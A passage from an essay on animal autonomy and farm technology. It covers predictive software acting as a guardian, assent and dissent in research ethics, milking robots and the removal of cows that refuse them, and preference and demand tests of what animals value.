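Guessing would get half the answers right on a yes-or-no question, so 70% accuracy leaves plenty of room for error in a decision about resuscitation. Researchers also cannot confirm a prediction with a patient who has already lost capacity, as Earp and colleagues accept. They recommend comparing how accurately predictors and relatives identify the preferences of people who still have capacity.

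A predictor of this kind cannot work for a cow, because she has never had considered views about risk or medical treatment for a guardian to reconstruct. Software could learn from her records that she uses the brush after milking and stays in when it rains. But these records only help predict what she will do, and a machine can usually find that out by giving her the option.

Wilkinson and colleagues similarly think it is probably inappropriate to predict what young people who will never have capacity would want if they had it. Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant and later accepted one, could say at 18 that she was glad she had changed her mind, but a patient who never gains capacity can't confirm or reject a prediction in that way. Wilkinson and colleagues do raise the less ambitious possibility of predicting whether a patient who still lacks capacity would later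 regret a decision. For a cow, this might mean predicting whether she will go out in the rain again after trying it once. A guardian could use that prediction, but only as further evidence about her interests.

### When the guardian owns the animal

The biggest problem with this view on farms is that the guardian usually owns the animal and can make money by overruling it. Parents don't normally earn more by refusing what a child wants. A farmer who limits a calf to eight litres of milk may sincerely believe that more would upset its stomach, but the farm also saves the cost of every litre the calf doesn't drink.

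An owner's own interests can change the decision even when the owner is honest and the model is good. Suppose software predicts that a cow will be worse off outside. If the forecast is right, keeping her in spares her ten units of harm, and if it is wrong, keeping her in deprives her of ten units of enjoyment. A guardian who cared only about the cow would keep her in when the forecast was more likely to be right than wrong. Now suppose keeping her in also benefits the farm by four units, and the owner gives these the same weight as the cow's. The owner will keep her in whenever the forecast has more than a 30% chance of being right. The figures are made up, but both guardians are using the same forecasts, so an inspector who checked only the accuracy of the forecasts would find nothing wrong.

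Dawkins argues that welfare and profit often go together. A chicken farm with ten houses might produce three million birds a year, so cutting deaths by one percentage point would save 30,000 birds. This is a good argument for improving animals' health, but a weaker one for giving them what they want. There she relies mainly on the hypothesis that contented animals have stronger immune systems, which she says urgently needs research. She is more cautious about profit in *Smart farming and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), where she warns that the drive for efficiency could take priority over welfare. *Smart farming & artificial intelligence*, Oxford's summary of that article, adds that farmers' use of welfare technology will depend above all on cost, and that technology that doesn't pay for itself will need other business models.

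One reply is to have an independent guardian, rather than the farmer, set the limits on what the controller may refuse. The farmer would then run the machine within those limits. But few people are both independent and well informed. The farm's vet knows the animals, but the farmer pays the vet. Vets may also lose influence. *Vets at risk of being bypassed by AI use on farms* (Simpson, 2025) reports a warning to farm vets that AI could leave them out. Welfare scientists are another possibility, though some of their funding comes from the industry too. Dawkins's project, a camera system that monitors chicken flocks, is receiving $271,865 from a programme funded by McDonald's and an American agricultural research foundation. This doesn't make her findings wrong, but a public inspector with no stake in sales would be better placed to set the limits.

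Another reply keeps the farmer as guardian but puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to overrule the animal. Wilkinson and colleagues list considerations for deciding whether to override a child's wishes, and most also apply to animals. Overriding is easier to justify when the child's choice would do serious harm or couldn't be undone, and harder when the child would resist. An otherwise beneficial treatment may not be worth giving if it requires repeated restraint.

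Shutting Baldy the rooster in at night would meet this burden, but keeping a healthy cow in on a wet afternoon probably wouldn't. A milk feeder would pour the ninth litre by default, and a farmer who wanted to stop it would need evidence that the extra milk was likely to make the calf ill. The farmer might still argue that the milk was too expensive, but that reason concerns the farm's interests, and the controller's settings should label it that way so that nobody mistakes it for care for the calf.

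With a burden of proof this heavy, a guardian would make nearly the same everyday decisions as someone who thinks the animal's own choice should decide. Their decisions would differ more as the software improved. If a model proved reliably better than the calf at judging how much milk would be good for it, even after counting the calf's frustration, a guardian should let the model overrule the calf. Those who believe that the calf's will has authority would say that the calf had still lost something. Browning and Veit would have to disagree, because on their theory nothing reduces the calf's welfare unless it changes how the calf feels.

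## The view that acceptance is not consent

When a cow walks into the milking robot and stands quietly while it milks her, this is her decision on the first view, and evidence that milking suits her on the guardian view. On the third view, her walking in doesn't give anyone permission. Consent between adults can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable, as when a patient agrees to surgery that would be assault without her consent. But her consent counts only if she knows roughly what the surgeon will do and that she is free to refuse. A cow knows that there is feed in the box, but not that the farm sells her milk or that it will probably send her to slaughter when she gives too little.

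Among people who agree that an animal doesn't give permission by walking into the machine, some think her refusal should still stop a procedure, even though her acceptance can't authorise one. Others think that choices made inside a system built for someone else's profit can't justify that system, however the machine responds to them.

### Assent and dissent in human research

The first position comes from medical research on people who can't give informed consent. Under the 2013 version of the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, a doctor needs consent from a legal representative to enrol such a person. If the person can give assent, which is agreement that falls short of informed consent, the doctor must seek that too. The doctor should also respect the person's dissent.

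US federal rules on research with children define assent as affirmative agreement, so a child who merely fails to object hasn't assented. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 covers studies of adults who lack capacity, including many people with advanced dementia. Researchers generally may not do anything to which such a person appears to object. Physical resistance, such as pulling an arm away from a needle, counts as objecting whether or not the person understands what the study is for.

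A child's assent isn't enough to enroll her in a study without an adult's permission, but her refusal can normally keep her out even if her parents have agreed.

### Extending dissent to animals

Fenton (2014), in *Can a Chimp Say "No"?*, used the ethics of research on children to work out what a chimpanzee's dissent should mean in harmful experiments. In a 2013 talk, *Personhood Beyond the Human*, Fenton concluded that dissent should affect whether researchers include a chimpanzee in a study, and that a generic appeal to the benefits of research can't justify harming chimpanzees. Fenton also opposed escape clauses that would let such research resume in places that were ending it.

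Kantin and Wendler (2015), in *Is There a Role for Assent or Dissent in Animal Research?*, consider research animals more generally and distinguish two kinds of reason for respecting an animal's preferences about taking part. Welfare-based reasons apply to every animal used in research. An animal that struggles is often frightened or in pain, for example, and holding it down tends to make this worse. Agency-based reasons concern an individual's control over its own life, and Kantin and Wendler argue that these apply at least to chimpanzees. Where agency-based reasons apply, researchers have an additional reason to respect dissent and should seek assent when they can.

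If welfare is the only reason to respect a cow's refusal, her refusal has the same standing as it does on the guardian view. It has authority of its own only if agency-based reasons apply to cows too, which Kantin and Wendler leave open. Pepper and Healey would say that these reasons do apply, at least in everyday matters.

Pepper and Healey also think animals can't consent, but they think an animal's assent can serve some of the purposes that consent serves between adults. This is plausible for stroking a dog, because the dog can perceive nearly everything that matters about being stroked as it happens. It is less plausible for robotic milking, because the cow can't perceive most of what she would be agreeing to.

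### Why refusal might count for more

Permitting something requires at least a rough understanding of it, but refusing it only requires finding it unwelcome. A cow who backs away when the milking cups touch a sore teat is genuinely refusing, even if she knows nothing about the dairy industry.

Acceptance and refusal are also supposed to have different effects. People ordinarily need a justification for handling someone else's body, and acceptance is supposed to provide one. After a refusal they still need one, so it is reasonable to set a higher standard for acceptance.

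Acceptance is also easier to produce. Laboratories use food rewards to train monkeys and apes to hold out an arm for an injection, a practice Fenton discusses alongside dissent in *Between the Species*. This is kinder than pinning the animal down, but the trainer has chosen the outcome in advance. Holding out the arm is better evidence of willingness if the animal can pull it back and still be fed. By contrast, a cow who stays away from a milking robot gives up the concentrate inside it, so her avoidance is harder to dismiss.

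These arguments show that an animal's refusal can be genuine without much understanding. The refusal may still be unwise, and some refusals would seriously harm the animal.

### The refused vaccine

A vaccination hurts for a moment and may protect a cow for months, but she feels only the needle. A lame cow may fight the metal crush that holds her for hoof treatment, although the treatment would let her walk without pain. Always deferring to her refusal would be a poor way to respect her, because it would leave her lame.

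The rules for human research allow some refusals to be overridden. In the United States, an ethics board can let a study go ahead without a child's assent if the study offers an important direct benefit to the child's health that is available only through the research. Under the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales, a person's objection doesn't block anything intended to protect them from harm or to reduce their pain or discomfort. Refusal therefore carries the most weight when the procedure is for somebody else's benefit.

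On a farm, this would let a vet treat the lame cow's hoof but not take repeated blood samples from her for a breeding company's database. Many procedures benefit both the cow and others. A vaccine, for example, may protect her, the rest of the herd and the farm's income. One test is whether a carer who earned nothing from the cow would still carry out the procedure. The staff at VINE, who sold no milk, gave medical treatment to animals that resisted, so necessary hoof treatment probably passes. Milking is harder to classify because a cow with a full udder needs relief, but the farmer also wants the milk.

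Even when people override a cow's refusal, it should affect how they carry out the treatment. They can sedate her, wait until she is calmer, or combine two procedures so that she goes through the crush once. Someone also has to decide that an exception applies, normally the owner on a farm. In *The autonomy principle in companion veterinary medicine*, Hiestand describes how veterinary ethics has followed human medicine away from paternalism and towards respect for autonomy, even though an owner stands between the vet and the patient. Researchers studying a child have to consider both a parent's permission and the child's own assent, whereas for a cow there is only the owner's permission. *Respect for Patient Autonomy in Veterinary Medicine* (Reyes-Illg, 2017) explores whether vets could also value the autonomy of the animal itself.

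### Cows who won't use the robot

One response to an animal that refuses is to leave it out and carry on with the others. On a dairy farm, this means selling or killing the reluctant cow. Johnson (2023), in *A new strategy for animal research*, argues that researchers have scientific as well as ethical reasons to attend to dissent. Results from animals often fail to carry over to people, and attending to dissent could help with this. Johnson compares several responses and concludes that only changing how researchers work could satisfy all these reasons, though it would reshape animal research considerably.

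In *Re-capturing bovine life*, Holloway, Bear and Wilkinson (2014) studied how this works in practice. They interviewed representatives of the three companies that sold milking robots in the UK, ten farmers who used robots and ten who used conventional parlours. They also spent long periods watching cows, people and machines on three farms.

One company representative told Holloway and colleagues that with a robot "the cow takes control of her own destiny". Farmers who had robots mostly agreed that their cows had more freedom, and described them as quieter and happier. A farmer with a conventional parlour said that robot users were "tricking their cows to milk them", apparently because of the feed in the milking box. Holloway and colleagues take this as a light-hearted remark. But people who did use or sell robots also described working hard to get cows to make the right choices. One farmer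 said that a cow with a full belly has no incentive to go for milking. A company representative said that some farmers switched the barn lights on or off in the small hours, when the robot was quietest, to get the cows moving. A farmer who let his cows graze penned the reluctant ones in front of the robot.

Some cows still didn't come often enough. One farmer said that cows who wanted milking only once or twice a day were no use in a robotic system, and that he was slowly "weeding them out". Another had sold five or six, according to a second paper from the same project, *Robotic milking technologies and renegotiating situated ethical relationships on UK dairy farms* (Holloway, Wilkinson and Bear, 2014). He said that "mentally they couldn't take it", and compared getting milked with people going to work. The comparison is a poor one because, unlike these cows, a person can understand a job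 before taking it and can resign without being sold.

Farmers can also breed for acceptance. The same paper mentions a breeding company that sold semen from bulls likely to father cows with the right body and temperament for milking robots. *Animal Deliberation* (Driessen, 2014) reports a case in which up to a fifth of a herd refused to use the robot. The farmer went back to a conventional parlour, so the refusal changed only how the cows were milked. Driessen notes that such refusals could also mean that cows are unwilling to take part in dairy farming, or at least unwilling without a reward.

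Removing reluctant cows makes a herd's acceptance look more complete than it was. Suppose five cows in a herd of 60 won't use the milking robot, so about 92% of the herd comes voluntarily. If the farmer sells those five, the figure rises to 100%, although no cow has changed her mind. A visitor who sees every cow walk in by herself can't tell whether the whole original herd accepted the robot or the cows that refused were sold.

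The interviews can't show how common removal is. The companies suggested the robot farmers, who then suggested neighbours with parlours, so the sample probably includes more satisfied customers than average. This makes the farmers' accounts of selling cows more believable, since they had little reason to criticise the technology. Some farms do keep reluctant cows. On one Dutch farm that Kramer and Bovenkerk visited, a farmer kept driving a cow to the robot because she wouldn't go on her own.

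### Where the idea of a free cow came from

In a study of Dutch dairy farms, Driessen and Heutinck traced how the idea that cows should have individual freedom developed alongside the milking robot. They interviewed people in the industry, went to farmers' meetings, and read trade magazines and online forums. In a conventional parlour, people bring the cows in, so the routine depends little on whether a cow wants to come. A robot is worth buying only if most cows come by themselves. As farmers reorganised their work around the robot, they increasingly saw good farming as letting cows take care of themselves.

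An ideal that appeared just when it became useful can still be right, and some farmers have followed this one when it was inconvenient. Driessen mentions a farmer who built a road crossing for cows, modelled on a railway crossing, where the cows decide when to cross and drivers have to wait. A Yorkshire farmer whom Holloway and colleagues call Simon refused to install one-way gates because he thought that forcing cows through them defeated the purpose of having a robot.

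Simon applied the ideal only up to a point. He kept his cows indoors all year so that he could control what they ate, and because he had no time to fetch them from a field. He also called two of his cows lazy because they lay in their cubicles until someone put them through the robot. A cow has little chance to be lazy about milking in a parlour, where people bring in the whole herd, but when farmers expect cows to come on their own, one who doesn't seems to be failing at her job. Holloway and colleagues draw on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who described kinds of power that shape how individuals behave instead of simply forbidding things, to interpret the cow's freedom as partly a responsibility to turn up.

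In *Respect for animal autonomy in bioethical analysis*, Millar (2000) examined the claim that cows come to the milking robot voluntarily. Millar used the ethical matrix, a grid developed by the bioethicist Ben Mepham. It has a row for each group that a technology affects, including animals, and columns for the principles of wellbeing, autonomy and fairness. Millar filled in only the cows' row and concentrated on their freedom of behaviour.

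The analysis distinguishes three kinds of access to a milking robot. With free choice, a cow can use the robot or not. With rewarded access, she gets something for going, usually feed. With obligatory access, she has to go through the robot to reach something else. The studies available at the time suggested that cows did not come mainly because they wanted to be milked, so robots depended on reward and obligation to keep them coming.

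Millar's categories don't correspond to barn layouts. Even in a free-traffic barn, the milking box usually contains concentrate feed, so in Millar's terms a cow's access is rewarded. A farmer can therefore truthfully advertise free traffic without offering free choice. The reward makes a cow's visit weaker evidence that she accepts the milking, though it doesn't make the visit involuntary, just as wages don't make people's work involuntary.

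### Whether a small choice is better than none

Defenders of the robot say that the fair comparison is with fixed milking times. *Factsheet Housing* (2019), from the Dutch dairy-industry programme Duurzame Zuivelketen, describes how cows have gradually gained freedom. Farms once kept each cow fixed in place, later barns let cows walk around, and now some cows can choose when they are milked. Kramer and Bovenkerk are more cautious. They say a robot gives cows only some freedom compared with conventional milking, but they count this as at least a minor improvement. Since they don't expect farming to change fundamentally in the near future, they think smaller steps may achieve more for now.

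This reply is good but limited. A conventional farmer in the Yorkshire study, whom Holloway and colleagues call David, tried not to keep his cows standing on concrete for more than two hours at a milking, and said that on many farms they stood for three. A cow who walks to an unoccupied robot avoids that wait. She can also stay lying down for a few hours if she would rather not get up.

The critics can accept all of this. Holloway and colleagues say that robots don't cause more ethical problems, or harder ones, than conventional milking. In Popula's *Milk Comes from Mechanical Cows* (2023), Holloway says that dairy farmers tend to have complex but caring relationships with their cows under either system. The critics argue that small choices can hide the absence of large ones. A cow may decide whether the robot milks her at two o'clock or at four, but she has no say in whether she becomes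 pregnant, whether her calf stays with her, or when she dies. Advertising her freedom to choose a milking time makes it easier for people to overlook those larger decisions.

Gaining a small choice can also mean losing a larger one. Many farmers who buy robots stop letting their cows graze, because it is hard to get the cows back from the field often enough. Simon's cows could choose when to visit the robot but never left the barn, while David's, which had no say over their milking times, went out to grass. The defenders are probably right that cows gain from a robot if the pasture stays open, but if it closes, it is doubtful that they have more choice overall.

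Even a real improvement wouldn't justify the whole arrangement. A prisoner who can choose his mealtimes is better off than one who can't, but choosing to have lunch at one o'clock doesn't affect whether he should be in prison. The second position doesn't prove that dairy farming is wrong. Someone could still defend dairy farming by arguing that cows on good farms have good lives or that people need the milk, but not by treating the cows' visits to the robot as a sign of their agreement.

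### A cow who has stayed away for 14 hours

Suppose a cow had her first calf two months ago, the robot last milked her at three in the afternoon, and it is now five in the morning. Under the Brazilian farm's rules, she was allowed to be milked again from eight in the evening at the latest. The system had flagged her as late by half past four, and someone is now on the way to fetch her. An older cow in mid-lactation could have stayed away up to two and a half hours longer before being flagged. A gap of fourteen hours is not extraordinary, since gaps on farms that milk twice a day average 12 hours and the overnight one is often longer.

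Whoever finds the cow must first work out whether she is refusing anything. She may be lame, or another cow may have blocked her way. Kaarlenkaski, who did fieldwork on Finnish farms with milking robots, found that both cows and farmers have difficulty learning to use the robots, and this cow hasn't had long to learn. If her foot hurts, she needs treatment, and she may be avoiding the walk rather than the milking.

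Suppose she is healthy, knows the robot well and has a clear path to it, but stays in her cubicle. On the first position, whether to fetch her depends on whom it would help. Six hours after her last milking, fetching her would mainly help the farm, so her refusal should stand. Later, a full udder becomes uncomfortable and may threaten her health, and fetching her is then more like treating a hoof. The farm's time limit doesn't show when that point comes. The limit is shortest for cows in early lactation, who tend to give the most milk, and a farm would set it that way whether it wanted to protect udders or yields.

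The person should check the cow's udder. If it is tight or leaking, they should walk her to the robot calmly, and otherwise they can leave her for a while. She went in willingly every day last week, but that didn't give permission for today. If she keeps staying away, the farm should change something for her, such as trying her at another robot, milking her in a parlour if it has one, or ending milking earlier in the lactation than planned. Selling her to a farm with a parlour might suit her, though it would separate her from the cows she knows, and sending her to slaughter would end her refusals without respecting them.

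Someone who holds the second position would probably fetch her too, but would also ask why she needs milking at five in the morning. Breeders selected her ancestors to produce far more milk than a calf drinks, and the farm took away the calf that would have suckled through the day. David, who made his living from dairy cows, thought that breeding for milk had pushed Holsteins too far and damaged their fertility and feet. The farm has helped create the need that now justifies overriding her. Relieving her is decent, but the farm can't count it in favour of the system that made it necessary.

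Both positions may therefore lead the same person to go into the barn and do the same thing. The farm would satisfy the first position if it fetched cows only for their own sake and changed its practice for those that kept refusing. Under the second, the owner would still have to justify breeding the cows, separating them from their calves and slaughtering them, and no change to the robot's settings could justify those practices.

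## Whether animals choose what is good for them

A guardian who treats a cow's choices as evidence needs to know how good that evidence is. So do people who think her choice should normally decide, because they want someone to screen out options that would seriously harm her. Welfare scientists have tested animals' choices since the early 1970s. At first they recorded which option an animal took, and later they measured how hard the animal would work for it.

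### From preference tests to demand tests

In a preference test, an experimenter offers an animal two or more options and records which one it takes. Fraser and Matthews (1997), in *Preference and Motivation Testing*, trace the use of such tests in farming to the Brambell Committee, which investigated the welfare of intensively housed farm animals in the United Kingdom. One member, the ethologist W.H. Thorpe, wrote in a 1965 appendix about African buffalo that were released into Nairobi National Park after living in pens. At nightfall the buffalo came back and tried to get into their old paddocks. Thorpe reasoned that because the buffalo had experienced both the pens and the park, people could fairly "ask" them which they preferred.

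The committee had also criticised chicken wire, a thin hexagonal netting, because it thought hens' feet couldn't grip it well. It recommended a heavier rectangular mesh. In 1973, Hughes and Black tested this by keeping hens in cages with a different floor in each half and observing how much time the birds spent on each. The hens had no strong preferences, but on the whole they favoured the chicken wire. The test usefully corrected a human guess about comfort, but it couldn't show which floor would do less damage to a hen's feet over a year.

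It also couldn't show how much the hens cared. Fraser and Matthews contrast preferring grapes to cherries with preferring a house to a dungeon. A preference test can miss this difference because the same animals usually face both options at the same time, in almost the same place. That leaves little random variation, so even a trivial preference can be statistically significant.

Dawkins tried to measure the strength of a preference by comparing it with hunger. In an experiment published in 1983, hens that had gone zero, three or twelve hours without food chose between a cage with litter but no food and a cage with food but no litter. Their motivation to dust-bathe in the litter seemed about as strong as their motivation to eat after three hours without food.

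She also borrowed the idea of demand from economics. In a demand test, the experimenter raises the effort needed to reach something and records how the animal responds. Suppose a cow pushes through a 10 kg gate ten times a day to reach feed and ten times a day to reach an empty yard. When the experimenter doubles the weight to 20 kg, the cow still goes to the feed nine times but to the yard only four times. The cow's demand for feed is inelastic because doubling the weight cut its visits by less than half. Its demand for the yard is elastic because those visits fell by more than half. Researchers usually measure elasticity as the slope of a line on a graph of visits against effort, with logarithmic scales for both. Here the slope is about −0.15 for feed and −1.3 for the yard, and anything between 0 and −1 counts as inelastic.

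If the experimenter keeps adding weight to the gate, the cow will eventually stop pushing. Suppose the heaviest gate she opens is 60 kg for feed and 30 kg for the yard. Researchers call these weights the "maximum price paid". In *From an animal's point of view*, Dawkins (1990) argued that the effort an animal will make is a guide to how it feels about a situation, and that an animal is likely to suffer if deprived of something for which its demand is inelastic, meaning that demand falls little as the required effort rises.

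In the best-known test of this kind, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, gave each of 16 mink an ordinary farm cage connected to seven compartments. One compartment had a pool of water, five others had a second nest, a raised platform, toys, a plastic tunnel or unfamiliar objects such as traffic cones, and the seventh was empty. The researchers weighted the doors with up to 1.25 kg, keeping each weight, including zero, for a week. The pool ranked highest on all four measures of value, which included elasticity and maximum price.

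The researchers then shut 14 of the mink out of certain compartments for a day at a time and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. Cortisol rose by 34% when the mink couldn't reach the pool and by 50% when they had no food, but it didn't rise when they couldn't reach the second nest or the empty compartment. The mink apparently still wanted to swim, even though they came from over seventy generations of captive breeding and had lived in farm conditions from birth.

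The hormone result isn't conclusive, because the mink whose cortisol rose most without the pool also tended to become more active, and cortisol helps to fuel activity. But *Measuring behavioural priorities in captive animals* also reports that when the mink were shut out, they kept trying to reach the food and the pool but not the other resources, which looks more like frustration than exercise. According to *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science*, demand tests consistently show that mink value swimming water highly, but the overall evidence on whether they need it is mixed.

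The mink also show why time spent is a poor measure of value. Englund and Cronin (2023), in *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, cite a study in which mink spent four times as long in nest boxes as in swimming baths when both were open. A test that counted hours would have ranked the nest boxes first. People also spend more time in bed than eating, but that doesn't mean meals matter little to them.

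Counting visits can mislead in a similar way. A mink that swims ten times a day for three minutes each can respond to a heavier door by swimming three times for ten minutes each. Its visits fall by 70%, but its total swimming time stays the same. *Measuring behavioural priorities in captive animals* recommends measuring the greatest effort an animal will make to reach a resource, partly because making fewer, longer visits doesn't change that measure.

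### What cows will push for

Most research on cows uses a weighted gate. Von Keyserlingk, Cestari and colleagues (2017), in *Dairy cows value access to pasture as highly as fresh feed*, tested 22 pregnant Holsteins at the University of British Columbia. In the first test, the cows had two and a half hours, starting an hour and a half after each milking, to push through a gate to fresh feed in the next pen. The gate started at 7 kg, and the researchers added 7 kg each day until a cow failed to open it in two consecutive sessions. They then moved the gate to the barn exit, 12 metres from a pasture where the cows had already spent five days, and started again from 7 kg. This time the same fresh feed was available indoors throughout, so hunger wasn't a reason to go out.

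The heaviest gate the cows opened averaged 36.9 kg for feed and 31.2 kg for pasture. Thirteen of the 22 pushed at least as hard for pasture as for feed. They pushed harder for pasture after the evening milking (29.3 kg) than after the morning one (23.6 kg), perhaps because the sun can make cows uncomfortably hot during the day.

The difference between feed and pasture wasn't statistically significant. If cows valued the two equally, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance in about one experiment in eight. But failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there isn't one. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% range from cows pushing 2 kg more for pasture to 13 kg more for feed. The title's claim that cows value pasture "as highly" is therefore stronger than the evidence. To support it, the researchers would have needed to decide in advance how small a gap counts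 as equal, then test enough cows to rule out a larger one.

The fixed order of the tests is another problem. Every cow did the feed test first, so she had more practice with the gate when she pushed for pasture, which may have raised the pasture figure. She was also further into pregnancy, which may have lowered it. The stopping rules differed too. The pasture test ended only when no cow in the group had gone out for two days, so a cow who skipped a couple of sessions could try again. Finally, the cows had fasted only briefly before the feed test, and would presumably have pushed harder for feed if they had been hungrier.

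None of this undermines the more modest finding that cows with a full trough indoors pushed about 30 kg to go outside. That gives farmers good reason to question the assumption that well-fed cows don't mind staying in.

The rotating brush, the plainest example of a machine that defers to cows, does well in the same kind of test. McConnachie, Smid and colleagues (2018), in *Cows are highly motivated to access a grooming substrate*, trained ten cows to push a gate to reach a brush, then fresh feed, then the same space without a brush, and then the brush again. The cows pushed about as hard for the brush as for feed, and less hard for the empty space, which shows that they weren't pushing just to get through the gate. The result hardly changed when the brush test was repeated at the end as a partial check on the effect of order.

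With ten cows, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between feed and brush. The procedures also differed, since the cows could try for the brush at any time over three days at each weight but had only 15 minutes a day to try for feed. Some cows kept trying to open the gate after it became too heavy for them to move, so they may have been limited by strength rather than motivation. If that happened with both feed and brush, the test would give similar figures even if the cows wanted one much more.

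### A hunger that a full trough hid

Dairy farmers usually stop milking a cow, or "dry her off", about two months before her next calf is due. To reduce her milk beforehand, some give her lower-energy feed. She may still be able to eat as much as she likes, so anyone who looked at the trough would think she had plenty.

Franchi, Herskin and Jensen (2019), in *Dairy cows fed a low energy diet before dry-off*, tested whether she does. They fed 16 cows a normal ration and another 16 a mixture of 70% normal ration and 30% chopped straw. Both groups could eat as much as they wanted, but the cows on the straw mixture took in about 45% less energy. The researchers then took each cow to a test pen with an open feeder of straw and a feeder of concentrate behind a gate. The gate weighed 8 kg at first and became 10 kg heavier each time the cow opened it and ate for three seconds.

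The cows on the straw mixture pushed up to 92.8 kg on average, compared with 19.9 kg for those on the normal ration. They typically took 35 seconds to start eating the concentrate, while more than half of the cows on the normal ration hadn't touched it when the five minutes ran out. Four of the cows on the straw mixture reached 178 kg, the gate's maximum, so the average probably understates how much they wanted the feed.

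Franchi and colleagues call this hunger, which is the most natural reading. But the cows on the straw mixture also got less concentrate at the milking robot, 1 kg a day instead of 3 kg, so some of their effort may reflect a wish for more of a food they liked. Still, their energy intake had fallen by nearly half, so they were probably hungry too.

A preference test between the straw mixture and nothing would have shown only that the cows ate it, and feeder logs would have shown only that they always had food available. The researchers detected the hunger only when they added a better option and made it hard to get. A controller that treats an animal's acceptance of what is in front of it as a sign of contentment could miss this kind of hunger.

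The experiment doesn't settle what the farmer should do. Reducing a cow's milk yield before milking stops may spare her a painfully full udder, and stopping abruptly at a high yield raises the risk of udder infection. The cows showed that the diet made them hungry, but not whether a week of hunger was worse than a swollen udder later.

### Choices that mislead

Kirkden and Pajor (2006), in *Using preference, motivation and aversion tests to ask scientific questions*, list four things that these tests can establish:

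- whether an animal is motivated to get or avoid something
- whether it prefers one option to another
- how strong the motivation or preference is
- whether conditions inside or outside the animal change it

The list doesn't include whether the chosen option is good for the animal. Kirkden and Pajor think the tests are a powerful way to assess welfare, but only when researchers interpret them carefully and combine them with other measures.

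Animals sometimes choose things that harm them. Kahnau, Habedank and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment*, point out that many animals strongly prefer saccharin, which has no calories, and that some prefer alcohol despite its effects on their health. Franks (2019), in *What do animals want*, gives the example of dogs and chocolate, which is poisonous to them. Animals may also make little effort to get things that benefit them. Sows in one experiment did not appear willing to work for a rubber mat, although earlier research had found that such mats help pigs stay at a comfortable temperature.

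According to Fraser and Matthews, an animal's choice may fail to serve its welfare if it cannot sense or understand the relevant facts, or if it has to weigh a benefit now against a harm later. Letting animals choose their feed is risky for both reasons. For example, concentrate has a delayed effect on the rumen.

A strong preference can also be a symptom of bad conditions. Franks describes experiments from the 1960s in which rats were highly motivated to get opioids. In later studies, rats housed in complex surroundings with other rats avoided the drug. From the first result alone, researchers might have concluded that a good life for a rat includes opioids, when the better response was to improve the cage. A weak preference can be a symptom too. Pigs and horses in poor welfare don't work for sugar water, which animals usually like. A depressed animal might therefore do little work for pasture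 or a brush, and a controller that gave each animal only what it worked for would give the least to the animal doing worst.

Animals can also choose badly when an option is unfamiliar. Dawkins (1977), in *Do hens suffer in battery cages*, offered hens a choice between a battery cage and an outdoor run. Hens that had lived in cages tended to choose the cage at first, but Fraser and Matthews report that a few minutes in the run changed this. Sows took longer to adjust. They strongly preferred the concrete floors they knew to metal and plastic ones, and this preference took several weeks to weaken. Thorpe's buffalo may have made the same kind of choice. They were used to the paddocks, whereas the park was new to them and smelled of lions, so their first nights there were a poor guide to where they would have been better off after a year.

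Cows' preference for pasture varies widely. *The Influence of Different Types of Outdoor Access on Dairy Cattle Behavior* (Smid, Weary and von Keyserlingk, 2020) reviews studies in which cows spent between 8% and 72% of their available time on pasture. The cows at the bottom of the range had grown up indoors, which may explain why they went out so little. Cows also go out less when it rains or when the weather is hot and humid, and they prefer pasture at night. Cows offered an outdoor area with soft bedding spent half of the night there in summer but only about 3% of the day, and in winter they spent just 2% of their time there.

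Averaging these figures would be a mistake. The gate experiment suggests that a cow who spends a fifth of her time outside may care a great deal about that time. The figures also depend on what else she can get. When cows in one study had outdoor access, they spent 81% of that time outside if there was plenty of grass and the farm restricted silage indoors, but 44% if there was little grass and unlimited silage. This is weak evidence, because there was only one group of cows in each condition. Smid and colleagues conclude that because cows' preferences depend on so many things, it may be particularly important to let them choose. For example, a door that cows can use in both directions would let them adjust to the weather better than a farm policy based on an average would.

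The method of testing can also change the answer. Dawkins (1981), in *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, found that hens cared more about litter on the floor than about space. They would enter cages so small that they could hardly turn round if that was where the litter was. Lagadic and Faure (1987), in *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types*, found that litter was a low priority compared with a larger cage, but their hens had to peck a key to make a motor enlarge the cage. Fraser and Matthews doubt that this properly measures the wish for space, because hens naturally peck to get food and walk to get somewhere new. They recommend repeating experiments with different equipment before trusting the result. That seems right, because a farm that designed its cages from either study alone could have got the birds' priorities backwards.

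Even a well-designed test covers only the options it includes. Bateson (2004), in *Mechanisms of decision-making and the interpretation of choice tests*, notes that most choice tests, like many statistical models of choice, assume that an animal's preference between two things doesn't depend on what else is available. Franks points out that this assumption can fail. An animal might prefer hay to silage, for example, but prefer silage to hay once a third feed is added. Franks also observes that an animal in an experiment can't indicate that the researchers left out what it wanted most.

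### Whether having control is good in itself

If being in control benefits animals, a choice can be worth offering even when the animal chooses no better than a guardian would. Englund and Cronin distinguish choice (selecting from more than one alternative) from control (being able to produce a desired result predictably). A cow can choose to walk to a milking robot, but if she can't tell whether enough hours have passed since her last milking, she has little control over what happens when she gets there.

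Much of the evidence concerns control over unpleasant things. In an experiment by Seligman and Maier, dogs that had received inescapable electric shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided. In a separate experiment with an unpleasant noise, monkeys that could press a lever to avoid it had about as much cortisol in their blood as monkeys that never heard it, while those without control had more. Some evidence concerns pleasant things too. Marmosets did better when they had extra light and heat, and better still when they could switch these on themselves.

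Studies of whether animals benefit from having a choice are harder to interpret. Gorillas and chimpanzees showed more signs of positive feelings when they could choose between indoor and outdoor areas. Polar bears paced less and played more when they had access to private dens, although they used the dens only 2% more of the time than when the dens were closed. Englund and Cronin take this to suggest that the bears benefited from having the choice and not from the dens. But a den might also help a bear that rarely uses it by giving it somewhere to hide when another bear bothers it, and the experiment can't separate this benefit from that of having a choice.

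To isolate the effect of control, researchers have to give two animals the same results while letting only one of them decide. Some experiments came close to this by letting capuchin monkeys either choose the order of a set of computer tasks or have the computer assign it. The monkeys preferred to choose, even when the computer used the same order they had picked before, and they performed better when they had chosen. Because the tasks and rewards were the same either way, this is good evidence that these monkeys valued choosing.

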